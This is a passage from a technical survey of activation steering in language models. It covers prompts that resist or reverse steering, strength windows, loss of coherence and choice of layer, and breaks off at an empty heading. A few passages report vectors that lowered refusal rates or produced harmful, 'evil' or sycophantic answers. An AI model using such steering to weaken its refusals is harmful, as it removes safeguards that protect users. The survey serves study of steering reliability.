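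Prompts on which steering does nothing or the opposite can make average probabilities misleading. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that steering was often harmful on test examples that already showed the behaviour. This held for mean-difference vectors and for vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation in the activations. According to the paper, these vectors are built to move negative examples towards positive ones, and the methods don't account for examples that are already positive.

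The upper limit on probability could add to this harm. When the probability is already close to 1, a fall in the logit difference changes it more than an equal rise does, so the mean probability can drop even if the mean logit difference stays the same. This can happen only if the logit difference falls on some prompts, but they need not be the majority.

The best evidence of true reversals comes from datasets in which some prompts form a separate cluster below zero. Rounding, a useless vector or a ceiling would not produce such a cluster. Steerability bias might, but it would then be causing a true reversal, since steering would still make the wanted answer less likely on those prompts.

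### Does steering backfire on 30–50% of inputs?

Tan and colleagues found that almost half the prompts in several of their datasets were anti-steerable, meaning that steering shifted behaviour in the wrong direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) cites them for the broader claim that contrastive activation addition does this on 30–50% of inputs, but Tan and colleagues don't give that range as a share of all prompts.

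Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) report the nearest overall figure in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter paper that preceded Braun's thesis. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of the same kind, with 500 test questions each. At α = 1, steering lowered the logit difference for about one third of all prompts.

The share of prompts on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven formats of training example, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. Depending on the format, steering backfired on between 29% and 43% of all prompts. On the six least steerable datasets, it backfired on about half, and with some formats the average effect was negative.

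The popular range thus seems to combine the average over all prompts, about 30%, with the figure for the worst datasets, about 50%. It doesn't hold for every behaviour, since only 3% of prompts backfired for the most reliable one. It also includes every negative change, however small, and comes from two-option questions, mostly on one 2023 model, so it shouldn't be applied to "inputs" in general. It would be fairer to say that steering lowered the score on about a third of multiple-choice prompts for Llama 2 7B, and on 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

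### Prompts that resist at ordinary strengths

A vector that fails at one strength might work at another. Becker and colleagues tested a method that chooses the strength, α, separately for each prompt. It measures how similar the prompt's concept is to the steering vector, draws several strengths from a range that depends on this similarity, and compares the resulting logit differences. On ten datasets from the Model-Written Evaluations, steering still failed on about a quarter of prompts.

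Becker and colleagues call these prompts anti-steerable, but they say the prompts show no meaningful shift except at extreme strengths, which is a null effect rather than a reversal. At α = 8, steering almost always moved the logit difference, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

The figure of one quarter for resistant prompts is close to a best case. For each dataset, the paper lists the vector that moved the largest share of prompts in the intended direction, even if that vector was made for another behaviour. These shares average 74% over the ten datasets, so the quarter may be the remaining 26%. If so, the resistant prompts include some that moved the wrong way. The average falls to 57% when each dataset is paired with the vector made for its own behaviour.

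The share falls further, to 46%, with ordinary contrastive activation addition at a single strength of 3.88 for all prompts. Only 37% of prompts then moved by at least 0.2 logits in the intended direction. This is worse than the result from Braun and colleagues, who found that about two thirds of prompts moved the right way. The stronger steering here may be one reason, although strengths from different set-ups aren't strictly comparable.

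On questions about coordinating with other AI systems, the vector made for that behaviour moved 45% of prompts in the intended direction, while a vector made for accepting more helpful, honest and harmless goals moved 77%. The second vector may have worked because the two behaviours are related, or because some general tendency, such as agreeing to a proposal, leads to the intended answer on both sets of questions. Either way, a prompt that doesn't respond to the vector made for a behaviour may still respond to a different one.

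The share of prompts on which steering fails also depends heavily on the model. Becker and colleagues report that, with the steering strength chosen separately for each prompt, 62% of prompts moved in the intended direction on Llama 3 8B and 94% on Llama 3.2 3B.

### Newer models and open-ended text

Steerability still varies markedly between concepts in recent models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured it with Tan and colleagues' slope on six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, using 38 multiple-choice datasets. They fitted each slope to a dataset's mean scores, so their results do not show what share of prompts is anti-steerable.

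A developer can expect a vector's average effect to carry over to similar questions, even though many individual prompts may depart from it. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models towards and away from seven behaviours, choosing the settings on one set of questions and testing them on another. The effects in the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945. They carried over less evenly to open-ended answers, which Raj tested for sycophancy, refusal and hallucination (stating invented facts).

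In open-ended text, some vectors hardly work on any prompt. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested vectors for a range of writing styles, using the best layer and strength for each style. Some still produced very little of the style, or incoherent text. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the least effective on both models tested, while bullet points and a formal tone were among the most effective.

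A low score does not always mean that steering moved the text the wrong way. *What Can We Actually Steer?* reported low scores for imitating public figures, but it compared steering with a prompt that asked for the role, so steering may still have worked better than no steering.

Judges usually rate text on a bounded scale, so a ceiling effect is easy to mistake for a steering failure. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that steering had little effect on traits for which the model already had an extreme score, such as 4.2 for agreeableness or 1.6 for neuroticism, compared with traits in the middle of the range, and describes this as expected. One could test this explanation by steering in the opposite direction. If a ceiling is the problem, a vector that can't make the model more agreeable should still be able to make it less agreeable.

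Steering can also backfire in open-ended text. Azizi and colleagues added a vector meant to make models refuse more harmful requests, and scored 50 answers in each condition. The refusal rate fell from 78% to between 36% and 44% on Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the layer, and from 62% to between 24% and 52% on Llama-3.1-8B. If the vector simply pointed the wrong way, subtracting it should have raised the rate, but at layer 10 of Qwen subtracting it gave 68%, still below the 78% without steering. That difference is only five answers, so it may be chance. Azizi and colleagues attribute the lower refusal rates to a small part of the vector that lies along directions to which the model's output is unusually sensitive. They also built their vectors from only 20 pairs of examples, while most other studies use hundreds.

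The same paper reports that the vectors had the wrong sign on three of four tasks when scored on the first token of the answer. This evidence is weaker because the paper defines the score as the probability of a wanted token minus that of an unwanted one, with no comparison to the unsteered model. If the unsteered model already gave the unwanted token a higher probability, the prompt would count as a reversal even if the vector did nothing. Random vectors "reversed" behaviour on 60–86% of prompts in most conditions by this measure. If the score measured only the change due to steering, one would expect about half.

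## Steering strength and the loss of coherence

Each steering strength counts as a separate treatment, so describing a vector's effect on a prompt requires a whole curve. Pharmacologists call a plot of effect against dose a dose-response curve. In steering, the dose is the strength α, and the response is whichever score the user chooses.

For written answers, the success window is the range of strengths between under-steering and over-steering. If raising α makes the text incoherent before it produces the behaviour, the prompt has no window, and no α will make that vector work on it.

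### Success rates across strengths

Fan and colleagues built a dataset called ASTEER to find out where these windows lie. They took 50 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and steered each one towards 150 concepts. They tried 45 strengths with mean-difference vectors and 18 with vectors from a trained classifier. Three small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B-it and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct) produced 1.42 million answers in total, and GPT-5-nano labelled each one as under-steered, successful or over-steered.

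The curves have the same shape for all three models and both kinds of vector. As α rises, under-steered answers steadily become less common and over-steered answers more common, while the share of successful answers rises and then falls. The table gives success rates for all strengths combined, and each range runs from the worst to the best of the six combinations of model and vector type.

| Level of concept | Examples | Success rate |
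|---|---|---|
| Low (format and wording) | emojis, capitals, exactly three bullet points | 7–15% |
| Middle (discourse) | a clarifying question, an explicit warning | 13–30% |
| High (persona, topic, framing) | a caring peer, a mention of machine learning | 13–27% |
| All concepts | | 11–23% |

In all six combinations, low-level concepts did worst and middle-level ones did slightly better than high-level ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a single vector captures surface features less well than abstract ones. The choice of concepts may also contribute. Several low-level concepts require an exact count, such as two sentences or five bullet points, so an answer can fail by having too much of the feature or too little. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that some of these concepts looked impossible to steer, but they kept them to cover hard cases.

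These rates include results at unsuitable strengths, so they don't show how many prompts a user could steer with a well-chosen α. If every prompt could be steered, but each only at a fifth of the strengths tried, the overall rate would be 20%.

The range of usable steering strengths varies greatly between concepts. For some, a small increase in α takes answers from under-steered to over-steered. The usable α also differs between models, partly because its units differ. Classifier vectors needed an α more than 20 times smaller on the Llama model than on the other two.

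*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* deals with this by measuring strength relative to the activation:

h' = h + α‖h‖v̂

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and v̂ is the steering vector rescaled to length 1, so α = 0.3 always adds a vector 30% as long as the activation. Raj keeps the usual formula but also reports the ratio of the added vector's length to the average activation length at that layer. Both measures make steering strengths easier to compare between layers and models, but two prompts can still respond differently to the same relative strength.

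### When prompts need different strengths

Fan and colleagues found that the window of strengths that work also shifts between prompts, though less than between concepts. Even a modest shift matters when windows are narrow. If a vector works on prompt A at strengths 2 to 4 and on prompt B at strengths 5 to 7, no single strength works on both.

| α | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
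| Prompt A | under | success | success | success | over | over | over | over |
| Prompt B | under | under | under | under | success | success | success | over |
| Success rate | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

No single strength works on both prompts, so the averaged curve never rises above 50%. A user who chose α separately for each prompt would succeed on both. The averaged curve would look the same if steering worked on prompt A at every strength from 2 to 7 and never worked on prompt B. In that case, adjusting α would not help with B, and the user would need a different vector for it. Plotting a separate curve for each prompt would distinguish the two cases.

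Averaging also smooths the curve, so a gradual curve for a dataset doesn't mean that any single prompt responds gradually. Prompts A and B both switch abruptly from one label to the next, but an average over many such prompts with different windows rises and falls gradually.

Fan and colleagues compared ways to choose the steering strength α, and their results give some evidence that the window of effective strengths differs between prompts for the same concept. One method applies the strength that worked best for a concept on training prompts to new prompts. Another tries up to 20 strengths on each new prompt, in an order suggested by a predictor trained on ASTEER, and stops at the first success. The second method succeeded on significantly more prompts.

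Part of that advantage could come from having more attempts. If the judge wrongly passed 1% of failed answers, independently each time, 20 attempts would produce at least one false success on 18% of the prompts that no strength can steer. The comparison supports choosing α for each prompt, but it probably overstates the benefit.

Steering can also harm coherence more on some prompts than on others, even when it adds the concept equally well. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* chose one strength for each method using English prompts, then applied it to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With mean-difference vectors on Gemma-2-2B-it, steering raised the concept rating by 0.31 points out of 2 both in English and, on average, in the other languages. But fluency fell by 0.26 points in English and 0.58 in the other languages, and relevance to the instruction fell by 0.27 and 0.61.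 A user would need weaker steering in those languages to keep the text as fluent as in English, and might then get less of the concept.

### A theory of the rise and fall

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effects of α mathematically for a much simplified language model. The paper assumes that each concept is a separate set of tokens and that the text so far contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more probable after a text of its own concept than after any other text. The model assigns each text a vector h and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits, with no layers in between. It has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector v is the mean difference between the vectors of positive and negative texts, as in CAA.

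The steered logits are W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv, so each token's logit changes along a straight line as α grows. Because the model has learned the probabilities exactly, the slope of that line for token z is, apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens,

M(z) = mean log p(z | positive texts) − mean log p(z | negative texts)

The steered probability of the token is then proportional to

p(z) × exp(αM(z))

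Probabilities must add up to 1, so one token can become more probable only if others become less probable. As the steering strength α increases, the logarithm of token z's probability changes at the rate M(z) − M̄(α), where M̄(α) is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Probability moves to the tokens with the largest M, which raises M̄(α). A token's probability therefore increases until M̄(α) exceeds M(z), and decreases afterwards. Only the tokens with the largest M become more probable at every strength.

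An invented vocabulary of three words, "the", "glad" and "joy", illustrates the effect. After a negative text, their probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. After a positive text, they are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The table shows the effect of steering the negative text.

| α | "the" | "glad" | "joy" | "glad" or "joy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
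| 2 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

At α = 1, the negative text has exactly the same probabilities as the positive text. The probability of "glad" peaks near α = 1.9, then falls as "joy" becomes more likely. The total probability of the concept follows an S-shaped curve and never falls, so a score that measured only the concept would keep improving while the text approached endless repetition of one word.

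The best strength depends on the prompt because prompts start from different probabilities. A positive text starts at the second row of the table and needs one unit less of α to reach each later row, so "glad" peaks near α = 0.9 instead of 1.9. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude from the general version of this result that users should adapt α to the prompt.

They also prove that weak steering raises the model's cross-entropy (its average error in predicting its training text) by about ½Vα², where V is the variance of M over the possible next tokens, averaged over texts. The increase has no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model already minimizes cross-entropy. Halving a small α therefore cuts the increase to about a quarter.

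Real transformers also rescale the residual stream to a standard size before computing the logits. If α is very large, αv is far larger than everything else in the sum, so only the direction of v remains after rescaling. The model then gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the prompt was, and the cross-entropy levels off.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 language models and 12 concepts. As α increased, the probability of most concept words rose and then fell, while that of a few kept rising. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0 and flat at large strengths. A judge's ratings of the concept in sampled answers mostly followed the S-shaped curve. The exceptions occurred at strengths where punctuation marks displaced the concept words and the text degenerated.

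These results support the predicted shapes of the curves, but the theory's assumptions are far from realistic. Real texts mix concepts, and abstract concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of words. The theory does not predict how far the peak moves between real prompts. It also cannot explain anti-steerable prompts, because in the simplified model a positive α raises the probability of the target concept after every text.

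Weak steering doesn't always make a model worse at other tasks. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* found that some vectors, applied at low strength, improved scores on tasks unrelated to the target concept, and that reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This is compatible with the theory, since a benchmark may measure something other than how well the model predicts its training text.

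### How coherence fails

Steering reduces coherence at a lower strength when it amplifies a trait than when it suppresses one. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. For all six personas on both models, coherence dropped at a smaller strength and more steeply in the amplifying direction. Izawa and colleagues attribute this to amplification pushing the model towards unusual text, since an extremely evil or helpless persona is further from what the model normally writes than a neutral one.

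The usual checks on a model's general ability can miss a loss of coherence. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, scores changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the written answers had become incoherent. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, had no clear relationship with coherence. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell modestly, and only after coherence had begun to collapse. Someone who tunes α with these measures alone could therefore choose a strength at which the model no longer writes usable answers.

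A score that combines behaviour and coherence can also mislead when it falls. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested vectors that make models give harmful answers, and counted an answer only if it was both harmful and sufficiently coherent. The count rose over the lower strengths and then fell as the text degenerated, so the fall doesn't show that strong steering made the model safe.

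*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi et al., 2026) measured how incoherence and wrong answers occur together. It tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that changes several features at once. Unlike CAA, Auto Steer takes these features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into many separate components. The models reasoned in writing through 171 MMLU questions while showing one of 14 behaviours, such as being humorous or concise. The table compares Auto Steer with a prompt that asks for the behaviour.

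| | Prompt, 8B | Auto Steer, 8B | Prompt, 70B | Auto Steer, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.62 | 2.24 | 4.94 | 3.89 |
| Correct answers | 66% | 46% | 87% | 73% |

Of the two Llama models, the larger lost less accuracy and coherence, but its losses were still substantial. Humour was among the most damaging behaviours to steer in the 8B model, with 32% of answers correct and a mean coherence of 1.4.

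Across all answers, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.302 on the smaller model and 0.307 on the larger one. Coherence therefore accounts for about 9% of the variation in whether an answer is correct, which makes it a poor guide to any single answer. But on average, answers with coherence near 1 were correct 30–35% of the time, and those with coherence 5 were correct 70–90% of the time.

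Sprejer and colleagues say that coherence directly predicts the loss of reasoning ability, but other factors could produce some of the correlation. They counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't mark its final choice in the required format, and this formatting failure occurred mostly in incoherent answers. They also pooled steered and unsteered answers, so anything that makes Auto Steer lower both coherence and reasoning scores would produce a correlation, even if incoherence itself didn't impair reasoning.

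Behaviour ratings in the same experiment clustered at "no effect" and "complete effect", with few in between. This is consistent with prompts switching abruptly at different strengths, but Sprejer and colleagues compared steering methods and did not measure how the ratings changed over a range of α.

### Steering within a capability budget

A user can manage the trade-off by limiting how much ability the model may lose. Raj did this in his tests of CAA, which steered seven behaviours up and down on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 56 cases. For each case, he chose the α with the largest effect on behaviour among those that kept losses on three benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. If no α both helped and met the limit, he left the model unsteered. He then tested each chosen α on new questions, requiring a clear effect in the intended direction and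 losses still within the limit.

| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable α | Of these, passed on new questions | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the strictest limit, steering still had its intended effect in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures were on the benchmarks. Some of these failures may reflect small samples, because Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit. With 1,500 questions, if steering corrects 2% of the answers and makes another 2% wrong, accuracy doesn't change, but the lower end is about −1 point. Raj acknowledges that the strict limit may therefore reject some harmless settings.

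Steering often disrupts the model in general, but its effects on behaviour came from the particular vectors, not from the disruption. Across the 109 different settings that Raj selected, CAA moved the average probability of the chosen answer by 0.124 in the intended direction. Random vectors of the same length and vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels had almost no effect. The strictest control used random vectors scaled to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by as much as CAA did, and their average effect was also near zero.

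Staying within the limit on some benchmarks doesn't prevent larger losses on others. At the settings chosen for a limit of 3 points, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell by an average of 10 points. However, Raj used only 64 of these problems, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%, and this rise correlated strongly (0.82) with the vector's relative strength.

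Steering also made some answers run on. Raj generated sets of answers to the same prompt with negative, zero and positive steering. In 12 of 288 sets, at least one answer had not finished after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven when steering away from refusal and five when steering towards hallucination.

### Varying the strength by prompt or token

If prompts need different strengths, an obvious remedy is to let α vary. Becker and colleagues' method sets α once for each prompt. Other methods change it from token to token, since a value that suits one token may be too high for the next.

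The simplest methods for varying steering strength during generation follow a fixed schedule. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes schedules that steer only the first few positions, or that reduce the strength linearly or exponentially as the answer grows. These schedules limit the total steering applied over a long answer, but they treat all prompts alike.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started from a comparison with prompting. They measured how an instruction such as "be sycophantic" changes the model's activations, and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method replaces it with

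h' = h + αλ(h)z

where z is a steering vector and λ(h) is a strength calculated from the token's own activation. They set λ(h) to w·h + b if that is positive, and to zero otherwise. Training chooses w, b and z so that the steered activations resemble those produced by a successful prompt.

To compare methods fairly, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted α until coherence averaged 80 out of 100, then compared how strongly the answers showed the trait, also scored out of 100. The table gives their results for steering at one layer, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

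| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector, same strength at every token | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Trained vector, same strength at every token | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Trained vector, strength varying by token | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |

Varying the strength added 10 to 12 points on each model. On the two Llama models, far more of the improvement over ordinary steering came from replacing the mean-difference vector with a trained one. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered at every layer, a constant strength already scored 96 to 99, and varying it made almost no difference.

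At the coherence that prompting achieved, token-specific steering at one layer also scored lower than prompting. It scored 67 and 75 on the two Llama models and 61 on Qwen, while prompting scored 92, 96 and 72. The all-layer version did slightly better than prompting on the Llama models and clearly better on Qwen, where it scored 84.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, vary the strength with a simpler rule that needs no trained gate. They measure how far each activation lies along the steering direction, ρ = h·v̂, and find the value m that best separates honest from dishonest training answers. An activation above m stays as it is. One of their methods reflects an activation below m to the other side:

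h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

With α = 1 and m = 0, an activation at −3 moves to 3 and one at −0.5 moves to 0.5. Another method moves every activation below m to the same target value.

On Llama-3.3-70B under a system prompt that told it to be dishonest, constant steering and both of these adaptive methods recovered much of the lost honesty at their best settings. The adaptive methods worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than constant steering, repeated less text in long conversations and generally did less harm to other abilities. The method with a fixed target still harmed those abilities on Llama when steering towards honesty. The activations for neutral prompts, such as ordinary knowledge questions, lay near or below m, so the method pushed them as if they were dishonest. Adaptive steering therefore depends on a feature that separates the activations that need steering from those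 that don't.

Learned rules similarly depend on their training examples. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (CLAS, 2026) calculates the strength at each layer and token as a linear function of the activation, and trains that function on examples of the desired behaviour. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) adds a penalty that pulls these learned strengths towards a fixed target value, so someone must again set a general level of strength. Heyman and Vandeputte also keep an overall α, and had to search for the value that gave the required coherence.

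Adapting the strength has not removed the side effects of strong steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* tested 23 methods and baselines, including the all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method, on two Gemma models. At its best overall setting, that method raised the concept rating by 1.2 to 1.3 points out of 2, more than prompting did, but it also caused more damage on a combined measure of fluency, ability and safety. Every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more damage on that measure.

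Choosing a better strength also cannot help when a prompt has no success window, and even Becker and colleagues' method failed on some prompts. On anti-steerable prompts, the vector needs the opposite sign. Heyman and Vandeputte's λ(h) is never negative, so with a positive α it can switch the vector off but not reverse it. The strength in CLAS can be negative, so it could reverse the vector on these prompts if the training examples included enough of them for the function to detect them.

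## The choice of layer

A prompt that doesn't respond to steering at one layer, at any strength, may respond at another. Changing the layer also changes the vector, because CAA builds a separate one for each layer. The activations at the new layer have a different length, and more or fewer layers remain to turn the steered activations into text.

### Where the concept appears

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) projected the mean activations of harmful and harmless requests onto one fixed direction at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B. In the early layers both means were near zero and the groups overlapped, so there was little difference for a steering vector to capture. In the middle layers the harmful mean was positive and the harmless mean negative. The groups remained separate in the late layers, but less strongly. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports a similar rise and slight fall in separation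 in every model it examined.

Another drawback of late layers is that little computation remains to act on the vector. At the last layer, adding αv shifts each token's logit by an amount that doesn't depend on the prompt, apart from the final rescaling. A sycophancy vector added there could make flattering words more probable but couldn't change how the model processes the question.

Having more computation left after steering may also be a disadvantage. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80 and hypothesizes that steering this early gives the later layers more opportunity to correct the push. Layer 33 was chosen after it had given clearer results.

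Dang and Ngo use the separation between groups to choose layers without any trial steering. They compute the mean difference vector at every layer and keep the one most similar, on average, to all the others. They then project the two group means at each layer onto this vector, and steer only where the projections have opposite signs. Because the rule depends on where zero lies, it accepts a layer with projected means of −0.1 and 0.1 but rejects one with means of 1 and 5, which are much further apart.

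Text stayed more coherent with this rule than with earlier methods that steer every layer. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of repeated four-token sequences fell from 82% to 2%, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B from 46% to 5%. On Llama-3.1-8B it barely changed (10% and 11%). But Dang and Ngo also changed how they steer, rotating each activation so that its length stays the same. Their test of layer choice alone measured behaviour, not coherence, so the rule may account for only part of the improvement.

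### The same strength at different layers

Activations tend to grow longer with depth because each layer adds to the running sum. Suppose an activation has length 50 at layer 10 and 200 at layer 28. A vector of length 10 is 20% as long as the activation at layer 10 but only 5% as long at layer 28. For this reason, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measures strength relative to the activation. Keeping the natural length of the mean difference, as Tan and colleagues do, should also help if the differences between activations grow with the activations.

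The best strength therefore depends on the layer. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which tests steering a model to answer in a chosen language, found that strong steering badly damaged coherence at early layers of Llama-3.1-8B but not at late layers. Vectors from a trained classifier worked at strengths of 1 and 2.5 only in the very early layers, and needed higher strengths beyond layer 10. Both results would be expected if early activations are short.

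Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that steering can also fail in late layers. They steered Gemma models with individual features from sparse autoencoders, looking for the smallest steering strength α that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. On the 9B model, only 2 of 75 features failed to reach this threshold at layer 20, but 46 of 100 failed at layer 36 of 42. (Each layer has its own features, so the two sets are different.) The failed features still affected refusal, since subtracting them at α = 20 lowered the refusal rate.

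On the 2B model, steering at layer 24 of 26 produced so much incoherent text that the threshold was no longer meaningful. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the activation length, which was about 188 at layer 24 and 75 at layer 22, so the same coefficients pushed about 2.5 times harder. That can't be the whole explanation, because the push was no stronger relative to the activation: it was the same if they multiplied each coefficient by the activation length, though larger in absolute terms, and weaker if they didn't. The result conflicts with *CLaS-Bench* on whether late layers tolerate strong steering, and the conflict is hard to settle while papers scale their vectors differently.

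Searching every layer at every strength takes a lot of compute, so Raj searched in two stages. He steered at each layer with α = −1 and α = 1, then tried nine strengths at the nine layers around the best one. He kept the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions, and only then checked how much ability the model lost at each strength. This method could miss a layer where steering works slightly less well but reduces the model's ability much less.

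### One best layer, or one for each prompt

Tan and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at one fixed layer each, because that layer was best for nearly all the datasets they checked. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) looked for the best layer for each prompt, using the same two models and 13 of the same datasets. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed layer in Llama, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 layers from it in Qwen, which has 40. It was early in the model for some prompts and late for others.

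These findings are compatible, because a layer can have the highest average steerability without being the best layer for any single prompt. The numbers in this invented example are steerabilities.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 13 | Layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Prompt B | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

A search over the dataset picks layer 13, but the best layer for each individual prompt is four layers away from layer 13. The search would pick the same layer for any dataset with a similar mixture of prompts.

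The distance in layers is also a poor measure of how much a user loses by steering at the fixed layer. In the example, each prompt loses only 0.4. Gadgil and colleagues found that steering each prompt at its second- or third-best layer still beat the fixed layer on average, while the fourth-best did not. So the fixed layer must be among the top three for at least some prompts. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, found that the most effective layers lie in a middle band and have similar vectors, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.65 on Llama-3-8B and 0.61 on Aya-Expanse-8B. It may therefore matter little which of these layers is best for a given prompt.

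*DimSteer* (2026), which presents a writing tool that lets users adjust style, also found a usable band of layers in a small test of six layers of Qwen3.5-4B on four prompts. No layer was best for every prompt and style, but layers 18 to 24 gave the most consistent results, so the tool always steers at layer 21.

The band of layers where steering works can differ between concepts. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) argues that testing every concept at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when it would work well at another layer. It finds promising layers by measuring how closely 500 activation differences per concept agree in direction at each layer. Gadgil and colleagues also chose their fixed layer separately for each behaviour. It was usually layer 11 or 13 on Llama, but 21 or 31 on Qwen, a wider spread than Tan and colleagues' results suggest.

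Gadgil and colleagues also prove, using a tiny model they constructed, that steering at the wrong layer can reverse the effect. Each activation in this model consists of two numbers. The behaviour score always rises with the first number, but it falls and then rises as the second grows. Between layers 1 and 2, the model replaces negative numbers with zero.

For one input, the second number starts far below zero. The layer-1 vector pushes it lower, which makes no difference because the model then sets it to zero. The vector also changes the first number, which raises the score from 1 to 3. The layer-2 vector raises the second number from zero into the harmful range, and the score falls to 0. For another input, the second number starts at 16 and the effects are reversed. Steering at layer 1 lowers the score from 1 to 0, and steering at layer 2 raises it to 6.

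The example works only if the score is a non-linear function of the logits. In the real experiments, the score is the difference between two logits, which is linear, so the variation must come from the non-linear layers between the steering vector and the logits.

### Predicting the layer from the prompt

Gadgil and colleagues also use the name Where to Steer for their method of choosing the layer before steering. They first steer each training prompt at every layer, calculate its steerability at each one, and label the prompt with the layer that scored highest. They drop layers that were never best, which leaves about 24 of 32 on Llama and 35 of 40 on Qwen. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large then converts each prompt into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. For each behaviour, they train a separate small neural network to predict the layer label from this list.

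For a new prompt, the user computes the embedding, uses the network to predict a layer from it, and adds that layer's CAA vector at the last token. These are the standard CAA vectors, so only the layer depends on the prompt. Labelling takes no more computation than the ordinary search for a fixed layer, because both steer the training prompts at every layer. On one GPU, this steering took 7 hours per behaviour for Llama and 11 for Qwen. Training the network took less than a second.

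The table shows mean steerability when steering at a fixed layer, a predicted layer and each prompt's true best layer. The values in the last row are approximate because Gadgil and colleagues report only average percentage gains.

| Layer | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for each behaviour | 1.259 | 1.493 |
| Predicted for each prompt | 1.502 (+19%) | 1.675 (+12%) |
| Best for each prompt | about 1.95 (+55%) | about 2.78 (+86%) |

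Prediction thus achieved roughly a third of the possible gain on Llama and a seventh on Qwen. It also reduced the share of prompts without a positive slope from 25% to 15% on Llama, but only from 17% to 15% on Qwen.

Some layers were best for only one training prompt, and these rare labels made the networks harder to train. Gadgil and colleagues therefore relabelled each prompt with whichever of its three best layers was most often the best across the dataset. This raised steerability slightly further, to 1.538 on Llama and 1.745 on Qwen. The gain from ignoring some of the differences between prompts is more evidence that exact layer labels are quite noisy.

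Changing the vector for each prompt helped more than changing the layer. Gadgil and colleagues also tested Learn to Steer, a method that predicts a separate vector for each prompt. With a fixed layer, it scored 2.098 on Llama and 1.888 on Qwen. Predicting the layer as well raised the scores to 2.363 and 2.071.

### Why the best layer sets too high a target

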